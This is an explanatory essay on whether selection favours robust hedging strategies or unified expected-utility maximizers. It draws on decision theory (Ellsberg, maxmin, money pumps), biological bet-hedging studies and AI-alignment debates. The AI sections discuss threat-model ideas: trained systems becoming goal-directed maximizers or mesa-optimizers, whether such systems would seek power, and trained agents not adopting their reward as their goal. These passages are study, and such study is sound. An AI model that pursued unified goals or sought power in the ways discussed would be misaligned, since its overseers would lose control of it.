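# Robustness versus optimality: does selection favour hedged rules of thumb or unified maximizers?

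## What the dispute is about

Robustness and optimality are two standards for judging a strategy. A strategy is optimal if, given a model of the situation, it scores at least as high as every alternative on some measure. It is robust if it still performs acceptably when the situation differs from the model. Biologists, economists and engineers have to weigh one standard against the other because model error, the gap between a model and the real situation, is almost never zero. The choice also matters for predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). Many arguments about advanced AI assume that competition and training push agents towards maximizing one coherent utility function, a single numerical ranking of outcomes. Critics reply that the same pressures favour agents that hedge, keep reserves and accept good-enough results, because those agents survive when the model fails.

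### A plan that is best on paper

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Linear Optimization* works through a small production problem. A company has $100,000 to spend on making a drug and can extract the active ingredient from either of two raw materials. Per gram of ingredient, material II costs about 0.05% less than material I. The most profitable plan therefore spends the whole raw-material budget on material II, for a calculated profit of $8,820.

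The ingredient content of material II, however, varies by 2% either way, while that of material I varies by only 0.5%. The optimal plan uses all of the ingredient, so a weak batch cuts output. Lecturers at HEC Montréal, a business school, calculate that profit then falls 22% to $6,889. If weak and strong batches are equally common, the plan earns about $7,850 on average. The robust plan buys material I, makes slightly fewer packs, and earns $8,295 as long as the ingredient content stays within these margins. A company with perfect data would earn 6% less by choosing the robust plan.

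Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested 94 real problems from NETLIB, a standard collection of optimization problems. In 13 of them, errors of 0.01% in the uncertain data could make the optimal solution violate some constraint by 50% or more.

Maximization failed here because the model left out the error. A planner who had included the 2% variation in the calculation and then maximized expected profit would also have bought material I, so the example is not evidence against maximization itself. But including the error requires knowing roughly how large and how likely it is, and much of the dispute is about how often anyone knows this.

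Robustness has a downside too, and its size depends on which errors the planner guards against. In another of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's examples, an investor chooses among 300 assets whose risk grows faster than their average return. An investor who maximizes expected return puts all the money into the most volatile asset. One who guards against every asset giving its worst return at the same time puts it all in the bank. One who assumes that independent assets will rarely all fail together spreads the money, and earns much more than the bank pays at almost no risk.

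### Expected utility, coherence and selection

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. It gives each possible outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), its utility, and a probability *p*(*x*). The value of an option is the probability-weighted average of the utilities:

V = Σ *p*(*x*) · *u*(*x*)

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that acts as if it calculated the probability-weighted average utility of every option and chose the highest. Utility need not be measured in money or reflect selfish goals. It can also build in caution, so caution by itself is not evidence against maximization. Someone whose utility is the square root of a payout values a sure 100 at 10 and an even chance of 250 or nothing at only 7.9, so this person turns down the gamble even though it pays 125 on average.

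Why should anyone's choices take this form? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the classic answer, a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It rests on three conditions:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two options, and its preferences do not run in a circle.
- Continuity: no option is infinitely better than another.
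- Independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a mixture of P with some third option to the same mixture of Q with that option.

For an agent that meets all three, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks options exactly as the agent does. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. If an agent's choices satisfy his axioms, an observer can work out its utilities and probabilities from those choices alone.

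An agent is coherent, in this sense, if one utility function and one set of probabilities can describe all its choices taken together. A coherent agent can still have bizarre tastes and false beliefs. The usual argument for coherence is that an incoherent agent may accept a series of trades, called a money pump, that leaves it worse off whatever happens.

Selection is any process that keeps or copies strategies according to how they perform, such as natural selection, market competition or the training of AI systems. It depends on results in the actual environment, including the parts that no model covered.

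In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing as a rival to maximizing. A satisficer sets a standard in advance, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. People looking for a parking space usually do this. Mixtures of the two are also common. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers may tune a machine-learning classifier for the highest accuracy while requiring only that its running time and false-alarm rate stay within set limits.

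### Fitting a utility function, having one goal, performing well

Calling an agent "a utility maximizer" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Calling an agent a maximizer may mean only that its choices fit some utility function. By itself, this claim is almost empty. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, drawing on the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above all others. For example, a machine that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rates twitching highest. The claim becomes more informative when the utility function is restricted to depend on particular things, such as money, offspring, or the state of the world at some later date.

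Shah concludes that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against him that coherence arguments give a reason to expect advanced AI to become goal-directed. She defines this as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Both positions can be partly right, since AI systems may face pressure to become goal-directed even if coherence does not logically require it.

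A much stronger claim, about the agent's machinery, is that the agent contains one unified goal and computes which action serves that goal best. The economist Milton Friedman defended models in which people behave "as if" they maximized, which allows that they may not actually do so. Simon thought economists had to consider how people decide. His example was chess, where choosing a move by exact calculation would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, so anyone who plays well must be using another method. The difference matters a lot for AI, because a system that stores a goal and searches for ways to reach it may find new means in situations that nobody tested. A bundle of habits that only resembles maximization in familiar conditions may stop resembling it in unfamiliar ones.

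The statement may also mean that the agent outperforms its rivals by earning more, surviving longer or leaving more copies. Neither a good fit nor a unified goal guarantees that. The drug company's planner had a single goal and computed the exact maximum, but a 2% error could still have cost the company a fifth of the profit. A satisficer with a well-chosen standard can do better without maximizing anything. Selection acts directly on performance, and acts on an agent's coherence or inner machinery only so far as these affect performance. An argument from "selection favours what works" to "selection favours agents with one goal" therefore needs a further premise about which machinery works under the errors and shocks that agents actually meet.

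### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

In the drug example, the size and odds of the error were known. Economists call this risk, and a roulette wheel is a pure example. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the evidence does not fix a single probability. The best-known illustration of ambiguity comes from Daniel Ellsberg.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. (Ellsberg's original version swaps red and black, which makes no difference.) Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays 10. The chooser first picks between betting on black and betting on red, and then between betting on "black or yellow" and betting on "red or yellow".

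Most people take black over red, since black has a known chance of one third and red could have any chance from zero to two thirds. Most also take "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", since its chance is known to be two thirds. Both choices are easy to understand, yet no single set of probabilities fits them:

- Preferring black to red requires P(black) > P(red).
- Preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), and so P(red) > P(black).

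Changing the utility function cannot explain the choices, because every bet has the same two outcomes and only the chance of winning differs. The choices violate Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so a coherent agent should ignore the yellow balls and choose the same way both times.

Ellsberg put such choices to economists and statisticians, many of them at seminars in 1959 and 1960. Some, including Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, violated the axioms and kept to their choices after reflection. A minority preferred the ambiguous bet both times, which violates the axioms equally. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that no set of probabilities could represent these people as maximizing expected utility, although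 their behaviour was "deliberate and orderly". Because the choices were hypothetical, they are evidence about what careful people endorse but leave open what selection would favour.

### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the cautious pattern an exact form. Their agent has one utility function but a set C of probability distributions, all of which it takes seriously. It values an option at the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, and picks the option for which this lowest value is highest:

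V = min over P in C of Σ P(*s*) · *u*(*s*)

Here *s* is a state of the world, such as the colour of the ball, and *u*(*s*) is the utility of the option's outcome in that state. When C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. For the urn, let *r* be the fraction of red balls, anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and let utility equal the prize.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value over all *r* |
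|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 10*r* | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10(1 − *r*) | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 |

In the worst case, black beats red by 3.33 to 0, and "red or yellow" beats "black or yellow" by 6.67 to 3.33. These are the choices people usually make. The worst case for the bet on red is an urn without red balls, and for the bet on "black or yellow" it is an urn without yellow balls. Because the worst case differs between bets, no single probability distribution can reproduce the ranking.

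The rule is extreme because it gives weight only to the worst distribution. Ellsberg himself proposed a milder rule, which averages the worst case with a best estimate and gives the estimate more weight the more one trusts it. If the best estimate is that red and yellow are equally common, this rule also yields the usual choices, unless one trusts the estimate completely.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, objected to the usual choices. Suppose someone must choose between two packages of bets, and a fair coin decides which bet in the package they get. Package A gives the bet on black for heads and the bet on "red or yellow" for tails. Package B gives the bet on red for heads and the bet on "black or yellow" for tails. Someone with the usual preferences likes A's bet better whichever way the coin lands, and so, it seems, should prefer A. Yet whichever colour is drawn from the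 urn, each package wins with probability one half. Ellsberg answered that bundling the bets with a coin changes the problem.

Valued separately under the maxmin rule, the two ambiguous bets in package B have worst cases of 0 and 3.33, which average 1.67. The bets hedge each other, since a shortage of red balls hurts one and helps the other, so together they are worth exactly 5. Package A is also worth 5, so a maxmin agent that evaluates the packages as wholes is indifferent between them, as Raiffa thought anyone should be. Gilboa and Schmeidler build hedging into their axioms. They keep independence only for mixtures with an option whose prospects are the same in every state, since such an option cannot hedge anything. They also require that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. They prove that an agent follows the maxmin rule exactly when its preferences satisfy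 these conditions and a few standard ones.

### Four views and where they part

One side of the dispute holds that selection produces maximizers, because competition and training remove wasteful choices until an agent's behaviour looks like the pursuit of one utility function. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues for a qualified version of this view. It accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, but says that humans should not expect to predict a strong agent's particular lapses.

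The opposing view is that selection produces hedgers, because a strategy that does best on average can still be wiped out by one bad year or one wrong assumption. A strategy can reduce this risk by giving up some average success for less variation over time, which biologists call bet-hedging.

Others hold that hedging is itself maximization, and that it looks different only when the analyst leaves out the uncertainty, the long run or the cost of thinking. Economists often treat Simon's limited reasoners this way, as maximizers under constraints. Multiplier preferences, a decision rule that guards against a trusted model being slightly wrong, can be interpreted similarly.

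The remaining view is that competition produces efficient but fragile systems. On this view, competitors remove spare capacity because keeping it puts them at a disadvantage in every ordinary year, until a small or unplanned-for deviation causes a large loss.

Much of the disagreement is about facts: how large model error is where selection operates, whether a disaster strikes individuals one at a time or a whole population at once, whether simple rules outperform optimized ones when data are scarce, and which decision rules survive when they compete. Some points are mathematical, such as whether a design tuned to one set of conditions must be fragile outside them, and whether a series of separate choices can lead a maxmin agent into a sure loss. The claim that hedging is maximization is harder to test, since it may be true of every successful hedger without showing how any of them makes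 decisions internally. Those internal workings are what matter for AI, where the questions are whether training produces systems with one unified goal and whether a system that hedged would be any less inclined to seek power.

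## The view that selection produces unified maximizers

The case for unified maximizers starts from the idea that incoherent agents waste resources. A machine with a long and messy development history can't be assumed to satisfy the conditions of the classic theorems, so Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, restated the theorems in terms of losses. Whatever an agent wants, it needs space, time, matter and energy to get it. Omohundro uses "vulnerability" to mean anything that wastes these resources by the agent's own standards. He argues that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer, and that a system able to improve itself will try to remove the ones it has.

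### Choices that lose money whatever happens

Arbital builds on one of Omohundro's examples. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a city it likes better. If it starts in Berkeley, three rides bring it back there $150 poorer. Because the agent would rather have the money, an observer can recognize the loss without knowing which city the agent ought to prefer.

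A subtler example is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, these choices contradict each other:

- Preferring the sure million requires *u*($1m) > 0.9 · *u*($5m).
- Preferring the 9% chance requires 0.09 · *u*($5m) > 0.1 · *u*($1m), and so *u*($1m) < 0.9 · *u*($5m).

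The contradiction can cost the agent money if the gamble happens in stages. Suppose the agent gets nothing unless a ten-sided die shows a 9. If it does, a switch set to A gives the agent $1 million for sure, and a switch set to B gives it a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the roll, the agent pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. If the die shows a 9, the agent now prefers the sure million, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. Whatever the die shows, the agent would have got the same result without paying anything if it had left the switch at A.

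The Allais choices matter for hedgers because they violate independence, much as the usual choices about Ellsberg's urn do. If every such violation led to a sure loss, an agent that followed the maxmin rule would face one too, like the taxi passenger.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales reconstructs the argument as follows. Any agent that does not maximize expected utility is open to a money pump. Sophisticated systems probably act competently and so avoid money pumps, so they probably maximize expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the first premise, arguing that no theorem proves that every agent that fails to maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that some available alternative beats. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, does not establish what happens to an agent that violates its conditions. The taxi example establishes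 a loss only for agents with circular preferences. The switch example also assumes that the agent does not foresee its own change of mind, since an agent that foresaw the change would not pay the first cent.

### What removes the waste

This kind of waste can disappear without anyone setting out to make the agent rational. Arbital points out that the agent or its programmers may notice that it has paid $150 for nothing. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, would also tend to remove the taxi rides, as would natural selection. Arbital's argument requires only that the better behaviour be available with a reasonable amount of computation. Arbital also allows that some process might produce a highly capable agent yet overlook one particular kind of incoherence, provided that the agent tolerates it too.

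Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes the same point about competition. He adds that reinforcement learning gives training an explicit objective by scoring an AI agent's actions with a number. But he cautions that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their own goal, especially in settings unlike the training environment.

Omohundro says that evolution creates pressure to be rational, but "only in the situations that actually occur". His example is a male bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. The bird flew at it for hours and came back every day for a month. If such bumpers had been common while the species evolved, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Omohundro expects self-improving AI to be different because it would look for its own weaknesses before anything exposed them.

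On this account, natural selection leaves a lot of incoherence in place. Full convergence on maximization comes from agents that understand themselves well enough to repair faults that have never harmed them. Training that rewards only results is more like evolution than like this self-repair, at least until it produces such an agent.

### What "appear" concedes

Arbital uses an example from probability to show why it claims only that optimized agents *appear* coherent. By the laws of probability, a claim A is always at least as likely as A and B together. Suppose A is a theorem and B is a lemma that makes A easy to prove. An agent asked about A alone may give it a low probability. When later asked about A and B together, it may spot the proof and give a higher one. The two answers violate the laws of probability, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the outside world.

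*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes this limit more precise. Making a large set of beliefs fully consistent is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time as the set grows. Any real agent can therefore be coherent only up to some level, where higher levels cover inconsistencies spread over more statements. The paper predicts that a language model that learns to avoid inconsistencies at one level will also avoid unfamiliar ones at that level, but not those one level up. If so, training removes the kinds of incoherence it tests for but can leave more intricate kinds.

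Arbital defends this view by arguing that a stronger agent could find and remove any lapse simple enough for humans to predict. Lapses that do the agent no harm may remain.

This defence doesn't specify how the agent works internally. A set of habits would meet the standard as long as nobody could identify a series of trades on which the habits lose. Arbital also accepts that some unknown way of making decisions might be better than expected utility theory. Developers might get a powerful but incoherent system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of computing power and preventing the system from revising itself. Arbital advises developers not to let a safety plan depend on advanced agents being coherent unless they have a fallback.

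### One planner for many problems

A better reason to expect unified machinery is that agents keep meeting new situations. A short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but no list covers everything that can happen in a varied environment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduces the term mesa-optimizer for a learned program that itself searches for good actions. According to the paper, varied environments should favour such programs because search can find the best action for each task, including completely new ones.

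*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) illustrates this with the job of an acquaintance called Benito. Benito has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, resolve neighbours' complaints at a party and ship books abroad by Christmas. He did many of these things only once, so he cannot have had a practised routine for each. Instead, he has a general ability to plan, which lets him take almost any goal and produce a workable plan.

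Such a planner can avoid examining every possible plan by ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version and using the answer as a guide. Someone with a crowded calendar, for example, plans a grocery trip by finding a free hour and then choosing a shop nearby. Finding a free hour first also works for meetings and holidays, because time is short for those too. Large problems also break into smaller ones of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can contain a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a planner that accepts any destination can also plan each part. johnswentworth argues that training favours such reusable machinery. A compact solution fixes fewer of a network's adjustable numbers and leaves the rest free to vary, so there are more versions of it for training to find.

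Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on the essay, adds that agents in the real world often face problems whose answers they cannot have memorized. If failure is fatal, selection directly favours generality. This is perhaps the strongest point in favour of unified agents, because it accepts the premise behind hedging, that models fail and surprises can be fatal. An agent that can work out a new response on the spot may need fewer reserves.

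How far training rewards compactness is less certain. Ivan Vendrov objects in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that evolution had to fit the plan for a brain into a small genome, while neural networks have many adjustable parameters. johnswentworth's essay moved him substantially towards expecting search inside trained networks, but he still rejected the argument from compactness, noting that engineers could shrink large language models only about twofold before performance dropped dramatically.

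*Risks from Learned Optimization* also allows that finely tuned rules of thumb may work better when developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run it, as was usual in 2019. By May 2026, according to Levine, AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. Tasks of that length leave much more room for planning during the task.

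An agent can have one planner without having one goal, as Benito does when he uses the same planner for a different goal every week. A single utility function becomes useful when goals compete for the same resources, a case Omohundro addresses with his resource balance principle. For example, a body has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help more than the lung tissue it displaces, the body gains from enlarging the heart. At the best design, a little extra space would be worth the same in either organ.

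The principle also applies to money and time. If one department of a firm spends $1,000 to prevent an accident when another could prevent an equally bad one for $100, the firm is wasting money by its own standards. It can detect this by comparing the departments on a common measure, but not if each department just follows its own routine. To make the comparison, though, the firm has to know roughly what each extra dollar achieves. If its estimates are wrong, moving the whole budget to the better-looking use repeats the drug company's mistake with material II.

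### Mammals and "strong coherence"

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2023), in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, doubts that selection produces unified goals. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its ultimate goals never change or, more precisely, if its actions roughly maximize the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. Humans and other animals are not like this. Fear, play, friendship and love helped mammals to survive and reproduce, yet mammals seem to value them for their own sake. DragonGod concludes that selection leaves agents with whatever ways of thinking correlated with past success. The essay draws on shard theory, on which values are influences on decisions, activated by particular contexts and strengthened or weakened by reward.

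DragonGod describes all this as low-confidence speculation. The mammal example shows that selection for one thing need not produce an agent that aims at that thing. It is weaker evidence against coherence, since an animal could value love, play and safety in fixed proportions and still maximize one utility function. DragonGod makes a stronger point against the maximizer view in the discussion below the essay, which is that human preferences change over time and their weights depend on context.

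*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that having many values reduces the computation an agent needs. Separate values can guide the agent without it calculating how each option affects one overall goal. A strict utility maximizer that ignored them would face a combinatorial explosion of possible sequences of steps. This is a serious problem for an agent that examines every plan, but much less so for johnswentworth's planner, which drops constraints and splits problems into parts.

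Several commenters replied to DragonGod that many contextual influences can still add up to coherent behaviour. For example, an agent that cares about both dogs and diamonds need not maximize a combined total of the two, as long as it avoids wasting resources that could have brought it more of either. Training could strengthen a habit of checking for such waste. One commenter expected agents of this kind to resolve the conflicts they notice among the things they care about, but not to want to become utility maximizers in every respect, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present preferences oppose.

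Another commenter went further and predicted that a superintelligent agent would refine its jumble of influences into something more like a utility function to get more of what it wants. The commenter considered animals no guide to this because they cannot rewrite themselves. DragonGod replied that this assumes the conclusion, and would refuse a pill that turned its taker into an expected-utility maximizer. Both sides may be partly right, because an agent that judges changes by its present values has good reason to stop paying for taxi rides that bring it back to where it started, but no obvious reason to exchange those values for a simpler set.

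The commenters also said that agents with changeable values could build maximizers without becoming maximizers themselves. DragonGod replied that people do not know how to design a sophisticated intelligence directly and can only find one through search-like processes such as training. Even if the commenters are right, a maximizer built on purpose is not evidence about what selection favours.

### What would rule out hedging

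Even if selection removes every sure loss that an observer could point out, hedgers could still survive, because a hedge sometimes pays off. The taxi passenger ends up $150 poorer whatever happens. A firm that pays $1,000 a year for a spare generator is poorer in every year without a blackout, but better off in a year when a blackout would have cost it $30,000. Omohundro's definition of a vulnerability covers only spending that brings no benefit. He expected self-improving systems to keep copies of their utility functions in safe places and to treat redundancy as very important.

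To rule out hedged strategies, including the bet-hedging that biologists describe, a defender of this view has to show that hedging is wasteful in the real environment, even after accounting for model errors. The generator is wasteful on average if and only if blackouts come less often than once in thirty years.

The waste must also affect the results on which selection acts. The Allais switch costs an agent two cents only if someone offers the right trades at the right moments. Where nobody does, the incoherence survives. A useful hedge may also look like waste for a long time. During ten years without a blackout, firms without generators earn more than a competitor that has one, whatever the true odds of a blackout, and may drive it out of business before the first blackout comes.

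## Evidence from biology that selection favours hedging

Biology offers a stronger case for hedging than the spare generator does, because a lineage that hedges can do worse on average and still take over. Populations grow by multiplying, so a bad year leaves fewer individuals to reproduce in every later year.

### Why a steadier lineage ends up larger

*Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (Frank, 2011) compares two individuals over two generations. One has two offspring, who each have two more, giving four grandchildren. The other has three offspring, who each have one, giving three grandchildren. Both lines average two offspring per generation, but the steadier one produces more grandchildren.

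Over a longer period, the size of a lineage is its starting size times the growth factor of every generation:

*N*ₜ = *N*₀ · *r*₁ · *r*₂ · … · *r*ₜ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln *N*ₜ = ln *N*₀ + ln *r*₁ + ln *r*₂ + … + ln *r*ₜ

If good and bad generations come independently of each other, the average of these logarithms settles towards its expected value as time passes. This value is the long-run growth rate, and the lineage with the highest one is almost certain to end up largest. (A lineage that maximizes it also maximizes expected utility, if utility is the logarithm of the number of descendants.)

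The geometric mean gives the same ranking. It is the constant per-generation growth factor that would produce the same final size. For the line with three offspring and then one, the geometric mean is the square root of 3, or about 1.73, while the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 2.

A short derivation shows how much variation costs. Write the growth factor as its arithmetic mean μ plus a deviation δ that averages zero. For small deviations,

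ln(μ + δ) ≈ ln μ + δ/μ − δ²/(2μ²)

The average of δ² is the variance σ², so the average logarithm is about ln μ − σ²/(2μ²). Converting back from logarithms gives

geometric mean ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ)

The geometric mean is approximately the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the mean. In Frank's example the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, which gives 1.75, close to the exact 1.73. A hedge that lowers the mean still raises long-run growth if it lowers the variance term by more. Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, add a third term, which depends on the shape of the variation. If two lineages have the same mean and variance, the one with occasional bumper years outgrows the one with occasional disasters.

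### A seed bank with good and bad years

Biologists first proposed bet-hedging to explain why some seeds of annual plants lie dormant while others germinate. Dan Cohen published the classic model in 1966. As an illustration, suppose half of all years are good, but which ones can't be predicted. A seed that germinates yields 4 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. Of the dormant seeds, 90% survive to the next year. If a fraction *g* of the seeds germinates, the lineage multiplies by 4*g* + 0.9(1 − *g*) in a good year and by 0.9(1 − *g*) in a bad one.

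| Seeds germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.52 | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 35.5% | 2.00 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 60% | 2.76 | 0.36 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3.69 | 0.09 | 1.89 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Full germination has the highest average, 2.0, but the first bad year kills the whole lineage. After ten years, the average outcome is 1,024 seeds for each original seed. That average comes entirely from the one history in 1,024 in which every year was good and the lineage grew more than a millionfold.

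Because good and bad years are equally common, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two yearly factors. It peaks when *g* is 2.2/6.2, or about 35%. The lineage then doubles in a good year and shrinks to 58% of its size in a bad one, so it grows by about 7.8% a year over the long run. Its arithmetic mean yearly factor is 1.29, far below the 2.0 of full germination.

The approximation from the previous section is unreliable when the swings are this large. It gives 1.10 for the best plan, which is near the true 1.08, but it gives 1.00 for full germination, which would mean a stable population when the population actually dies out.

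The best plan combines two strategies that would each fail alone. Dormant seeds dwindle by 10% a year, and a lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out, but a lineage that mixes the two grows. Hidalgo, Pigolotti and Muñoz (2018), in *Stochasticity enhances the gaining of bet-hedging strategies in contact-process-like dynamics*, found the same effect in simulations where individuals compete for space. Each individual chose at random between a safe, poor way of reproducing and a risky one that was better on average. Some mixtures persisted for very long times in settings where either choice alone led to quick extinction. Mixing helped more when the environment was more variable and when individuals could reproduce only into neighbouring sites, a restriction that makes chance births and deaths matter more.

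### Two ways to hedge

The seed bank is an example of diversifying bet-hedging, in which one genotype produces individuals that suit different conditions. Each seed's survival is still uncertain, but the seeds depend on different conditions, so the lineage's overall success varies less. The bacterium *E. coli* hedges in a similar way. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, about one cell in a million in a fast-growing population is a "persister" that does not grow. Persisters can survive an antibiotic that kills growing cells and then restart the population. Their descendants include the same small share of persisters, so the difference is not genetic.

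In conservative bet-hedging, every individual follows the same safe plan. Suppose a hardier plant let all its seeds germinate, and each yielded 1.1 seeds in any weather. Its average would be lower than the best seed bank's 1.29, but its population would grow faster, at 10% a year instead of 7.8%. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) mentions the flowering time of the herb *Lobelia inflata* as a likely case from nature. Calvo and colleagues describe the two types as ends of a continuum.

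Variation alone is not evidence of hedging. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* gives a strict definition, under which the variation must lower the arithmetic mean of success across environments and raise the geometric mean. It must also arise among genetically identical individuals and help against changes that the organism could not have sensed using fewer resources. These conditions are hard to check in the wild. Tal and Tran point out that individuals in a mixed population may differ genetically, each suited to its own conditions. Genetically identical cells can also differ because they specialize, even in a stable environment.

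### Three decades of desert annuals

Researchers have tracked winter annuals on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona, since 1982. These plants sprout after autumn and winter rain and die before the summer heat, so only their seeds survive to the next year. If dormancy is a hedge, a smaller fraction of seeds should germinate in species whose success varies more from year to year. Venable (2007), *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, tested this prediction by comparing species. *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, a summary by the site's Desert Laboratory, reports that 21 years of data confirm it, with lower germination fractions in species more sensitive to variation in rainfall.

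Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, calculated how much each species should hedge. Field workers visited the plots after every autumn and winter rain, mapped each new seedling and followed it until it died. They also took soil cores, usually in February, to count the seeds that had not germinated. Across the 12 species, the average share of seeds that germinated in a year ranged from 9% to 69%.

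The researchers put 32 years of plant records and 25 years of seed records into a model of competing plants. In each simulation, a rare mutant with a different germination fraction tried to spread through a resident population over 1,500 years. They repeated this until no mutant could spread. They included competition because Gremer and Venable's 2014 study of the same plants indicated that models with competition predict delayed germination better.

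The predicted best germination fraction was below 100% for all 12 species, as the hedging account requires. The predicted fractions had a correlation of 0.65 with the observed ones, which is good support for a simple model but leaves more than half of the variation between species unexplained. Competition may also explain some of the dormancy, since it can favour delayed germination even when the weather never varies.

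The plants often held back more seeds than was optimal in the model. Gremer and colleagues suggest that thirty years may be too short to include the rarest disasters, which would have shaped the plants over a much longer history. If so, the plants hedge against events missing from the researchers' data, and a planner who optimized on those data would hold back too few seeds. But they also give less interesting explanations. Some years may lack the combination of warmth and moisture that seeds need to germinate, and the plants' genetics or physiology may prevent them from reaching the optimum.

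### When sensing beats hedging

An organism that can predict future conditions has less need to hedge. In the seed-bank example, a plant with perfect foresight would germinate every seed in good years and none in bad ones. Its population would grow by about 90% a year, compared with 7.8% under the best strategy without a forecast. If the forecast is right four times out of five, the best strategy is to germinate about 74% of the seeds when the forecast is good and none when it is bad, which gives about 31% growth a year. So even with a fairly reliable forecast, the plant still hedges by keeping about a quarter of its seeds dormant in years forecast to be good.

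Real desert annuals also combine the two. In all 12 species they studied, Gremer and colleagues found that more seeds tended to germinate in years when plants went on to do well, although the pattern was statistically clear in only seven. In their simulations of nine species, plants with the observed year-to-year changes in germination could invade a population that germinated the average fraction every year. In the other three species, the fixed fraction did better.

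An imaginary plant that always germinated in the right years beat both kinds in every species. While it was rare, it multiplied by between 1.5 and 2.3 a year against a population with a fixed germination fraction. Hedging is therefore second best here, and the plants need it because their forecasts are poor. *Evolutionary dynamics of competing phenotype-structured populations in periodically fluctuating environments* similarly concludes that sensing and adjusting works best when changes are regular and leave enough time to react, while spreading risk suits irregular and unpredictable changes.

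These results partly support the argument that agents able to work out new responses need fewer reserves. Better prediction reduces the optimal amount of hedging, but it removes the need for hedging only if the prediction is nearly perfect or mistakes do little harm.

### Bacteria that evolved a random switch

Field data can show that a hedge fits its environment, but not how the hedge arose. Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues watched one evolve in an experiment published in 2009. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment in detail. The team started 12 separate lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that does not normally switch visibly between forms, and moved each line between still and shaken broth every three days.

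At each move, the researchers spread the bacteria on plates and discarded every colony that looked like the type that had founded the round. They started the next round from a single colony that looked different, so any lineage that kept its appearance was eliminated. This rule imitated an immune system, which may learn to recognize a common type of germ and miss a rare one.

For eight rounds, the lines survived by acquiring new mutations that changed their appearance. In the ninth round, 2 of the 12 lines produced bacteria that switched at random between two forms, one with a thick outer capsule and one mostly without one. These bacteria could change their appearance without another mutation.

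The researchers traced nine mutations in one of the switching lines and found that the last was enough to cause switching. Leiden University's *Bacteria evolve gambling behaviour* (2009) describes it as a change to a single letter out of 6.7 million in the bacterium's DNA. The mutation caused switching even when the researchers put it into the original ancestor. But its spread depended on the earlier mutations, which had left the switcher's immediate predecessor less fit than that ancestor. Thus, even when hedging takes only one more mutation, it may not spread until its competitors are weak enough.

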